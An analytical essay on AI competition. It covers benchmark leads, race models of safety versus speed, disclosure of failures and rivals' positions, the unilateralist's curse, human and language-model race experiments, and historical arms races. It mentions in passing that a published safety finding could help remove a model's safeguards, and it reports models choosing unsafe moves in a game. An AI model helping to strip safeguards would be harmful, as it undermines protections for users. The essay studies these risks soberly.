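Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures count each change of model, even when a company overtakes its own older model.

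The differences between leading models can be too small to measure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model between February and April 2026 that scored between 156.1 and 156.7, according to Epoch AI. The uncertainty range for each score was more than 10 points wide. Epoch AI also warns that scores can shift as new data arrive and that developers may report only their most flattering results. To limit the effect of selective reporting, it runs its own tests and uses independent ones.

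The gaps are wider further down the ranking. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The general index may understate the gap in dangerous skills, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

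These lags are in months, but the race model measures a gap relative to the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Dividing the lead by the time full precautions would take gives a rough conversion. If they would take six months, a four-month lead is a gap of about 0.67, and a seven-week lead is a gap of about 0.27. In a race without luck at maximum enmity, those gaps would mean disaster risks of 33% and 73%. If full precautions took only six weeks, either lead would be long enough for complete safety.

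Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, and developers probably disagree about it. It is therefore useful for a developer to disclose its safety timetable alongside a capability. A rival that learns only that it is four months behind cannot tell whether the leader has time for full precautions.

These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so one company could be months ahead of another with the same index score. Disclosures about models that rivals haven't seen are the most likely to change behaviour.

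### Whether leads grow

Frequent changes of lead do not necessarily show that luck matters a great deal in AI, because developers that are nearly tied would also trade the lead often. Nor does topping a benchmark table mean that a developer has won the race. Many changes of lead might matter little before one of them puts a developer permanently ahead. That could happen if AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because a developer with better models would then improve them faster.

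When progress speeds up as models improve, a lead does not necessarily grow in months. Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, one four months behind the other. The follower speeds up when it reaches the point where the leader did, so it stays four months behind. But those four months now contain more progress, so if the pace doubles, a gap of 8 index points becomes 16. The lead in months grows only if the leader has something the follower will not have at the same stage, such as more computing power, or if it stops releasing models that the follower could learn from.

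The data on released models do not clearly show leads compounding so far. The average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four between Epoch's two estimates, but a one-month change could reflect a few release dates or a change in the index. The longest lead on record is still the first one, GPT-4's. These data are only weak evidence against compounding, because the feedback would begin inside companies, with models outsiders cannot test.

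If leads do become decisive, firms can have an incentive to race even at an expected loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything and all firms share the risk of catastrophe. It finds a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms develop and deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. The region grows as the danger rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms race at an expected loss once there are enough of them, but they model how market structure affects the trade-off between speed and safety, not how firms' knowledge of each other affects it.

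*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes a near winner-take-all prize and does not show that real developers face one. It finds that verifying rivals' research slows the race during development but creates instability in the final "breakout" stage. An agreement to share capability measurements might work for years and then fail when the measurements show that someone is close to winning. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar change in their model of safety research and the speed of development. Tied firms both pause while their capabilities only slightly exceed what safety research can handle, but race once capabilities far exceed it. News of a tie may therefore do much less harm early in a race than near its end.

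### The case against a single winner

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's lead over the others really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero, but the short leads since 2024 support the same conclusion. Models that run on a personal computer catch up with the frontier quickly, so Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage at a fixed level of capability and has to keep improving its models or offer better services around them.

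This is a good argument about today's market, in which several companies can sell similar products at once, but it is more relevant to enmity than to m. If second place is still profitable, a developer loses little when a rival wins safely, so it has less reason to gamble. Both m and enmity can also differ between pairs of competitors. American companies might treat each other as ordinary commercial rivals while their government regards a Chinese lead of any size as a disaster.

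Low stakes in the market would not be enough to make developers careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts. The first is the contest to be first. The second is discounting, which makes firms value early profits more than later ones. The third is that part of the harm from a disaster falls on others. The second and third would remain even if every developer were sure of a share of the market.

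The commercial reading allows more disclosure. If luck matters a lot and second place is worth having, news of a close rival gives a developer little reason to cut its precautions, so even a small benefit from openness could justify publishing. If a small lead decides everything, the size of the gap matters far more. A lead longer than the time needed for full precautions is fairly safe to reveal, provided that rivals believe it. The race models give developers the most reason to avoid telling a bitter rival that it is a few weeks behind an unreleased model.

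## When the hidden fact is bad news about safety

A developer that learns about a rival's alarming test result also learns something about its own next model, so it has a reason to slow down whether it is ahead or behind. There is some evidence of this reaction in the drug industry. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) cites Krieger's (2021) finding that when a drug company abandoned a project, competitors working on similar technology became more likely to abandon their own, even though they now had less reason to fear that the company would beat them.

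During the Second World War, American and German physicists separately worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but neither side could use the other's private estimate of this shared danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, would have stopped if the probability had been above about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had the right model. In Germany, Werner Heisenberg could not give the armaments minister, Albert Speer, a final answer about whether the reaction would stay under control.

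### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose five developers could each launch a certain kind of system, and launching it would have a value to the world of −1. None of them knows this. Each estimates the value with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and launches if its estimate is positive.

A single developer wrongly launches 16% of the time. All five hold back only 0.84⁵, or 42%, of the time, so at least one launches 58% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It happens even though every developer in the example wants what is best for the world and the estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic of the five decides for everyone.

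The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, so the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Similarly, the first developer to launch in an AI race will tend to be the one that knew least about the dangers.

Sharing the estimates helps a great deal. The average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a group that acts on the average wrongly launches about 1% of the time. A majority vote does nearly as well, at 3%. But these figures hold only if the errors are independent and the members have good intentions.

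| | One developer alone | At least one of five | Five acting on their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 16% | 58% | 1% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| Independent errors, and each developer gains 0.5 from launching | 31% | 84% | 13% |

Developers that use similar tests and read the same research will make some of the same mistakes. These correlated errors make the curse milder, but they weaken the remedy much more. Polborn describes an early hydrogen bomb test that released two and a half times the predicted energy. Its designers had all assumed that lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, was nearly inert, so averaging their estimates would not have exposed the mistake.

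A dishonest report can make pooling worse than leaving the decision to one honest developer. If one of the five developers inflates its estimate by 3, the group's error rate rises from 1% to 19%. Voting limits the damage because exaggerating doesn't give a developer's vote more weight. If one developer always votes to launch, the majority is wrong 12% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who decided earlier that the project was a bad idea and so never built the capacity for it. A meeting of the leading AI developers has this problem, because a company that stayed out of the race for safety reasons would not be invited.

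Developers could protect themselves without communicating by demanding better evidence when more of them are able to launch. If the values of possible launches average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to launch only when the estimated value is above 0.54 with two developers, or above 1 with four. Four developers that follow this rule make the mistake in the example about 9% of the time, instead of about 50%. They would still go ahead 94% of the time with a launch truly worth +1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes a similar point against the common view that the curse affects any group, whatever its members are like. The rule works only if each developer knows roughly how many others there are and trusts them to follow it too, which is hard to arrange among companies that hide their projects.

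The same arithmetic applies to stopping. If a pause is truly worth +1 but needs all five developers to join, at least one wrongly refuses 58% of the time. It also applies to disclosure, because publishing a safety finding can be dangerous, for example if readers could use it to remove a model's safeguards. If several developers have made the same discovery, the one least worried about misuse decides whether it becomes public. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, a magazine that figured out how the hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation in the 1970s, when probably only four governments knew.

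The main objection to restraining unilateral action is that such action has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have offset an excessive respect for authority. The second point applies better to whistleblowers than to product launches, because an employee who wants to publish a warning usually faces strong pressure to keep quiet, while a company that wants to launch is already under pressure to hurry.

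### A race in which firms can hide failures

Bobtcheff and colleagues add competition to the problem. In their model, several firms compete to be the first to launch the same kind of project, which is good with probability p₀. Launching costs I. The first firm to launch earns 1 if the project is good and nothing otherwise, and the other firms earn nothing.

The firms run tests while they wait. A good project never fails a test, so one failure proves that the project is bad. If it is bad, each firm discovers a failure at a random time, at an average rate λ and independently of the others. A firm that finds a failure gives up. With probability x its rivals hear about the failure immediately, and otherwise they never do. A legal duty to report incidents, for example, would raise x.

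Take two firms, with p₀ = 0.5, I = 0.8 and λ = 1 a year. Launching breaks even when a firm is 80% sure that the project is good.

If firms disclose every failure, silence means neither has found one. A bad project gets through both firms' tests for t years with probability e⁻²ᵗ, so after t years of silence both believe the project is good with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵗ). This probability reaches 0.8 after 0.69 years, when both try to launch. A firm that planned to wait longer would lose the race to a rival that launched slightly earlier.

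If firms disclose nothing, each can rely only on its own tests. Until its rival is due to launch, a firm's belief after t years is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which reaches 0.67 after 0.69 years and 0.8 after 1.39 years.

Even then there is a winner's curse. Suppose both firms plan to launch at 1.39 years, and a coin toss decides who goes first. If the project is good, both are still in the race and each wins half the time. If it is bad, the rival has probably found a failure and quietly dropped out, so a firm that is still in the race usually wins unopposed. Winning therefore lowers a firm's belief that the project is good from 0.8 to about 0.70. Neither firm wants to launch at that lower belief, so they cannot settle on a fixed date. In equilibrium, each picks a date at random from 1.39 years onwards.

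| Share of failures disclosed | Earliest launch | Average launch date | Bad projects that firms launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 years | 1.82 years | 25% |
| Half | 1.01 years | 1.28 years | 25% |
| All | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 25% |

With disclosure, the firms know more at any given date, but they use the extra information to launch sooner and are no more certain when they do. If waiting a little longer would bring a profit, one firm would launch just before the other to take that profit, and this continues until no profit is left. All the good projects and a quarter of the bad ones go ahead under every disclosure rule. The firms' gains from the good projects exactly equal their losses on the bad ones, so their combined welfare is zero in every row.

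The result changes if the firms can agree on when to launch. With a discount rate of 10% a year and full disclosure, they would do best to wait about 2.2 years, and would then launch 1% of bad projects. With no disclosure, they would wait about 4.5 years and launch 2% of bad projects. Disclosure now raises the expected value of the project from 0.058 to 0.076, because neither firm has to rush to use what it learns.

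Reducing the reward for coming first also helps. If the losing firm earns 0.1 whenever the project is good, the firms wait until they are 89% sure that it is good, and they launch 12.5% of bad projects, half as many as before. This is why Bobtcheff and colleagues would soften competition first and promote transparency afterwards. A windfall agreement like the one Bova and colleagues analysed is one way to reduce the reward for coming first.

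### Why one rule for everyone can backfire

Disclosure also affects welfare when one firm discloses more than the other. Suppose firm A hides all its failures and firm B reveals all of its own. B learns nothing from A, so it will not launch before 1.39 years have passed. A can wait until then without risking that B launches first. By that time A has the results of both firms' tests, and if neither has had a failure, it is 94% sure the project is safe. The two firms launch only about 6% of bad projects.

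In this model, the best policy is to encourage one firm to disclose and discourage the other from doing so. That would be hard to defend in practice, since the secretive firm takes all the profit. Governments usually impose the same requirement on every firm. B's extra disclosures then help A avoid bad projects, but A's disclosures make B confident sooner, so A has to hurry.

Either effect can be larger. Suppose a new rule raises A's disclosure rate from 0% to 50% and B's from 50% to 100%. At a launch cost of 0.8, the rule raises the firms' joint profit from 0.038 to 0.046. At a cost of 0.6, it lowers joint profit from 0.033 to 0.027. If second place pays 0.2 instead of nothing, with the cost still at 0.6, the rule raises welfare.

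Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider paying firms to disclose. A moderate payment works best, because a small one leaves both firms secretive and a large one makes both open. These findings suggest that more disclosure does not always help. But the model treats every failure as final, whereas AI developers can often fix the faults they find, so it is not a good guide to how much a real AI company should reveal.

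### When failure harms other people

In this model, firms lose only their launch costs when a project fails, and welfare counts only the firms' profits. A dangerous AI system could harm many people who have no stake in the race, so a result of zero welfare is much less reassuring for AI.

Bobtcheff and colleagues briefly consider a planner who cares more about failure than the firms do. At a launch cost of 0.8, this planner prefers secrecy if a failure harms society more than four times as much as a success benefits it. Each launch then does more harm than good on average, and secrecy at least delays it from 0.69 years to an average of 1.82.

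This is a rather weak argument for secrecy. The firms still launch a quarter of all bad projects, so the same number of disasters happen, but about 13 months later. The delay is worth more if someone uses it to prepare, but outsiders would gain far more from an agreement on launch dates, which cuts the share of bad projects launched to 1% or 2%.

A disaster might also harm both firms, whichever caused it, but with full disclosure this need not make them more careful. A firm that is 80% sure the project is safe and expects its rival to launch at any moment faces a 20% risk of disaster whether or not it launches first. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice, and both firms still launch at 0.69 years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives the same "cancellation effect" in a different model, and predicts that even warnings from smaller disasters would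 not slow a winner-take-all race.

The two models suggest that the effect of sharing bad news depends on what kind of news it is. Proof that a system will fail stops everyone, because nobody profits from launching it. But developers who learn that a failure would be worse than they thought may all continue if each expects the others to go ahead. The timing of their decisions also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts its result with a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins. In that study, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

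In the original model, a firm that finds a failure gains nothing by warning its rival. It has more reason to do so if the rival's disaster would hurt it too. But the rival has to believe the warning, and Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that firms cannot report failures they did not find. Without that assumption, every firm would claim to have found a failure to scare off the others.

### Knowing how careful a rival is

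A rival's safety level, unlike a safety finding, is a fact about the rival's behaviour, and a developer can learn it without learning anything about the technology. A developer that learns its rival is careful might feel able to be careful too, or might see a chance to get ahead.

The race model with luck can show which reaction is stronger. Suppose two developers are equally capable, and one learns that the other has committed to a safety level r. The first developer's best reply, s, satisfies

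m(1 − P)(s − (1 − e)r) = 1,

where m is decisiveness, e is enmity and P is the first developer's own chance of winning. If no safety level is high enough to satisfy the equation, full safety is best. These are the best replies at an enmity of 0.9.

| Rival's safety level | Best reply when m = 2 | Best reply when m = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

A careful rival makes the developer more careful in every case. The rival is slower, so the developer has less need to hurry, and the rival's victory is less likely to end in disaster. A reckless rival has the opposite effect, which is consistent with the imitation Fernández Domingos and Han observed in their experiment.

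A public commitment to safety can benefit the developer that makes it. At m = 6, two developers that choose their safety levels at the same time both choose 0.37, and the risk of disaster is 63%. If one visibly commits to full safety, the other raises its level to 0.80 and the risk falls to about 15%. The committed developer wins only 24% of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.30 because disaster is much less likely. This works only if the rival believes the commitment, and a developer that can secretly break its commitment has a strong incentive to do so.

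Reassurance is harder if any competitor can cause the disaster, whether or not it wins. In Polborn's model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A disaster occurs if the loosest choice exceeds an unknown limit. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a player's chances. A player that is stricter than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, and the player that values winning most determines how reckless they all are.

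Suppose there are two players, and each values winning a tenth as much as avoiding disaster. If every possible limit is equally likely and the contest is moderately decisive (3 on Polborn's measure), the risk of disaster is about 7%. If one player comes to value winning five times as much, the risk rises to 23%, even though the other player's preferences have not changed. So even when four of five developers are known to be careful, the risk can still be high if the fifth is secretive and badly wants to win.

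Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two competitors, provided that nobody values winning more than avoiding disaster. With five players, the 7% risk falls to 4.5%, because each is less likely to win by loosening its restrictions a little. Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda reaches the opposite conclusion, because in its model a larger share of resources goes to speed when there are more firms.

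### When safety knowledge encourages risk

Developers can share their safety methods as well as their safety levels, but sharing methods can encourage recklessness. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each of two states can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state uses it, but may lead states to use it when they would otherwise have chosen the weaker one. The paper calls this risk compensation.

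Suppose the states have equal knowledge, and a shared discovery cuts the risk of each attempt to use the powerful version from 25% to 15%. If the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, then with the settings from the paper's charts, the total risk of disaster over the race changes as follows.

| Enmity | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 16% |

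At the lower level of enmity, the states switch from the weaker version to the powerful one after the discovery, so the race becomes more dangerous. To leave them safer than before, the discovery would have to cut the risk of each attempt to below about 8%. At the higher level of enmity, they were already using the powerful version, so any reduction in its risk makes them safer.

Sharing a partial safety advance with a bitter enemy may therefore be safer than sharing it with a milder rival, though most governments would be inclined to do the opposite. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially, or should focus on making the weaker version safer so that states have less reason to choose the powerful one. Both suggestions assume that someone can tell how close the rivals are to changing their behaviour.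 The model also assumes that each state knows exactly what the other knows, but no AI developer has that knowledge.

A report that a rival is careless can also push a developer to launch early, even one that fears disaster more than defeat. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable laggard that is hostile enough will deploy a technology it barely understands. A leader that expects this may deploy a riskier version of its own, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

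## What people and states do when they can see a rival's position

The race models assume that competitors choose the best response to whatever they learn about a rival. People often respond in other ways, and few experiments have tested how they respond in settings that resemble an AI race.

### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran such an experiment online between June 2024 and July 2025. They paired strangers and asked each to act as a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

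Unsafe development also paid more in each round. It earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe development. But at the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Only those players faced this risk, and its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

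Average earnings in a nine-round race show what the players were up against.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Any lead wins the whole prize in this race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. At the two higher risk levels, a pair does far better if both players stay Safe. But one Unsafe move nearly doubles a player's earnings unless the rival notices and responds.

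Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The data did not support the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference.

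The findings about rivals are more likely to reflect chance patterns because they come from exploratory analysis, which researchers choose after seeing the data. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient is about 0.61, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

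The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives a weaker result. Its coefficient is 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This regression allows each pair to have its own tendency to play Unsafe, so part of the larger estimate may come from differences between pairs rather than imitation.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* offers weaker evidence about position than its title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. A simpler regression that averages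 over all these situations shows no clear effect of position.

Fear of falling behind could still lead players to make unsafe moves, even though these figures don't show it. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who take risks whatever their position. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to assign the lead at random.

### The experiment that would test secrecy

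All the players could see their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the study cannot show what concealment would do. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency among the policies that might reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour, but they did not test it. Transparency could instead increase unsafe behaviour if players copy what they see, since more than half of the choices here were Unsafe, but a player who sees nothing might assume the worst about the rival.

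Removing a rival's choices from the screen isn't enough to hide them. Each round's earnings depend on both players' choices, so players who see their own earnings can work out what the rival did. They can also infer the rival's choices from total progress, because each Unsafe move adds an extra half step.

A cleaner design would give each player a random head start, equivalent to the capability x in the race models, and have each choose a safety level once. Players in one group would know neither head start, those in a second would know only their own, and those in a third would know both. A disaster would wipe out both players' earnings, and the loser of a safe race would also get nothing, so enmity would be 1. If the head starts were spread over a range twice as large as the advantage of dropping all precautions (µ = 2), Armstrong and colleagues' formulas predict disaster risks of 0%, 33%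 and 42% in the three groups. Researchers would learn more from players' chosen safety levels than from counting disasters, because telling 33% from 42% by counting would take over 500 races in each group.

A second version could keep the repeated rounds but vary whether players see their rival's moves immediately, after a delay, or never. This would test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that competitors can maintain a safe pace only if they discover violations quickly enough.

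### Language models in the same race

Results so far suggest that language models are poor substitutes for people in these experiments, although using them would be much cheaper. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven models played the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

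Behaviour differed more than the averages show. Individual people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. These rates are closer than people's to the theoretical predictions of about 99% and 2%.

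The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For people, the best predictor was the rival's previous move, with 48% of the total weight in a statistical model. The figure was similar for Claude Sonnet 5, at 51%, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended mostly on the gap between the players. Hiding the rival's moves from GPT-5-nano might therefore make no difference, but it would be wrong to conclude the same about people.

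The models may not have been able to follow the race. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of an eighth, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not give the same full test to the seven models whose play they compared with people's. They also found that a sentence describing how fond of risk the company's executive was could raise a model's rate of Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. A developer that asked such a model how to respond to a rival's announcement might get an answer that depended mainly on the wording of the question.

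Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the human experiment, recalculated its main result from the published data and got almost exactly the same coefficient. This makes a mistake in the calculation unlikely. Nobody has yet run the race with new human participants, so the result has not been replicated.

### Choosing what to hide in Intelligence Rising

In each turn of the game Intelligence Rising, the teams playing governments and companies committed to their actions without knowing the others' plans, and each could keep its research or policies secret afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when all research was public, a race between the technology companies almost always followed.

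The paper gives no comparable figure for games with secret research, and teams also raced in secret, so it is hard to attribute the racing to the research being public. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened. The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games.

In quite a few of the games, the second-place team learned of the leader's project from published research or by spying, and attacked to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI. The race models leave out this reaction. Revealing a wide gap is safe in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it may provoke an attack if the laggard can sabotage the leader.

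The facilitators noticed that building up military strength was less destabilising than building up cyberattack capacity, and suggest that this may be because teams inevitably built up military strength in public. But they add that players seemed to think cyberattacks broke fewer norms. Players may therefore have used their cyber capacity more readily for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

Agreements to slow down did badly when compliance was secret. In the few games that had one, a facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply or cheat, and at least one team with substantial research capacity usually chose to cheat. Cheating was easier when players had put less effort into verification.

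No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is the most worrying result, though it has little to do with what the teams knew about each other. At least 39 of the 43 games included participants who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance of the dangers is an unlikely explanation. Some players may just have wanted to see how the story ended, since the game couldn't cause real harm.

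### Four races between states

In their 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate how much risk their model expects a laggard to take.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear non-proliferation treaty: low risk |

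**The missile gap.** In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that belief. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that the false belief pushed the United States into a risky build-up that openness might have prevented.

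The figures for 1961 are about right. An American intelligence estimate that September, after spy satellites had begun to return photographs, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The usual count of four leaves out the launch pads at the Soviet test range, but including them would not change the comparison much. Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that the United States had produced over 1,000 missiles by 1965. It had deployed fewer than 900 that year, and the number deployed peaked at 1,054 in 1967.

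The order of events is a bigger problem for the argument. The United States built most of its missiles after 1961, when it already knew it was ahead. Fear of a Soviet lead may have started the build-up, but correcting the mistake did not stop it. By then the armed forces had plans, the manufacturers had contracts, and a new president had campaigned on closing the supposed gap.

The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how many precautions a state has dropped. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model only to races to invent a new technology, which they distinguish from races to accumulate more of an existing one. Much of the missile build-up was accumulation. The worst known accident of the missile race happened in the Soviet Union, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe as proceeding more slowly because its leaders knew they were ahead. In October 1960, a new Soviet missile exploded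 on its launch pad while technicians hurried to repair it with the fuel still on board, killing dozens of people and possibly more than a hundred.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Each side had known that the other was working on a satellite, but President Eisenhower did not treat the American project, Vanguard, as urgent until after Sputnik. The rocket carrying the first Vanguard satellite exploded on the pad on 6 December, and the United States reached orbit on 31 January 1958 with a different rocket. By the mid-1960s, the United States was spending over 4% of the federal budget on its space agency.

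This case fits best of the four, because a rival's capability became public overnight, the gap was only four months, and the side that was behind hurried. The evidence that it also became reckless is weaker. A failed launch without a crew wastes money and embarrasses the country but endangers few people. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a sign of the danger, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. The Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, would be a better example, but it came almost ten years after Sputnik, when each side had seen many of the other's launches.

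**South Africa's secret bomb.** South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1989, dismantled them, and admitted to them in 1993. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race, because rivals did not know how far behind they were. The manuscript calls the weapons thermonuclear, but they were simple uranium bombs.

But South Africa had nobody to race. Its neighbours had no means of building a bomb, and the superpowers that opposed its programme already had thousands. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States. Under pressure from both, and from several other governments, South Africa called off the test. The discovery of part of the programme therefore led to restraint, which much stronger states imposed.

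**The non-proliferation treaty.** Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most countries without nuclear weapons don't race to build them because the gap between them and the nuclear powers is wide and publicly known, which makes racing futile. But the treaty also offers these countries help with civilian nuclear technology, and they risk retaliation if they build weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint comes from knowing the size of the gap.

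Argentina and Brazil, two of the countries they name, are a better test of a different prediction. Each had a secret nuclear programme and worried about the other's, and neither was far ahead. The model predicts a dangerous race if such close rivals reveal their positions to each other. Instead, the two countries exchanged visits to their nuclear sites during the 1980s and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, and neither built a bomb. They shared information gradually, by agreement and while relations were improving, so their case looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's repeated monitoring than a single alarming revelation.

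Emery-Xu and colleagues call these cases illustrations, and with one case in each cell, the cases can't be much more than that. The researchers picked the cases and judged the level of risk themselves, after building the model. A fairer test would list every technology race between states, have people who didn't know the model's prediction judge how careful each laggard was, and then compare those ratings with the table.

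Such a list would include an accident that the manuscript's introduction mentions but its table omits. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, partly because those in charge feared that the United States would catch up. One of the programme's laboratories released anthrax in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 (the manuscript gives 1982), killing at least 66 people. The secrecy and carelessness are easy to document, but it is unclear how large the Soviets thought the gap was.

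### The German bomb that never came

The race for the atomic bomb is a clearer example of what happens when a state overestimates its rival. Fear of a German bomb was one of the main reasons for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, but Germany never even got a reactor working. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the matter in 1939, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues have him writing this to Roosevelt, who had died two years before *Newsweek* printed the remark in 1947.)

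In late 1944, before the Manhattan Project had finished its bomb, Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project once he learned there was no German bomb to fear. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent most of the project's money.

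As with the missile gap, learning that a rival was weak did not end the race that fear of the rival had started. Good information about a competitor is probably most useful before a government or company has hired staff, signed contracts and promised results.

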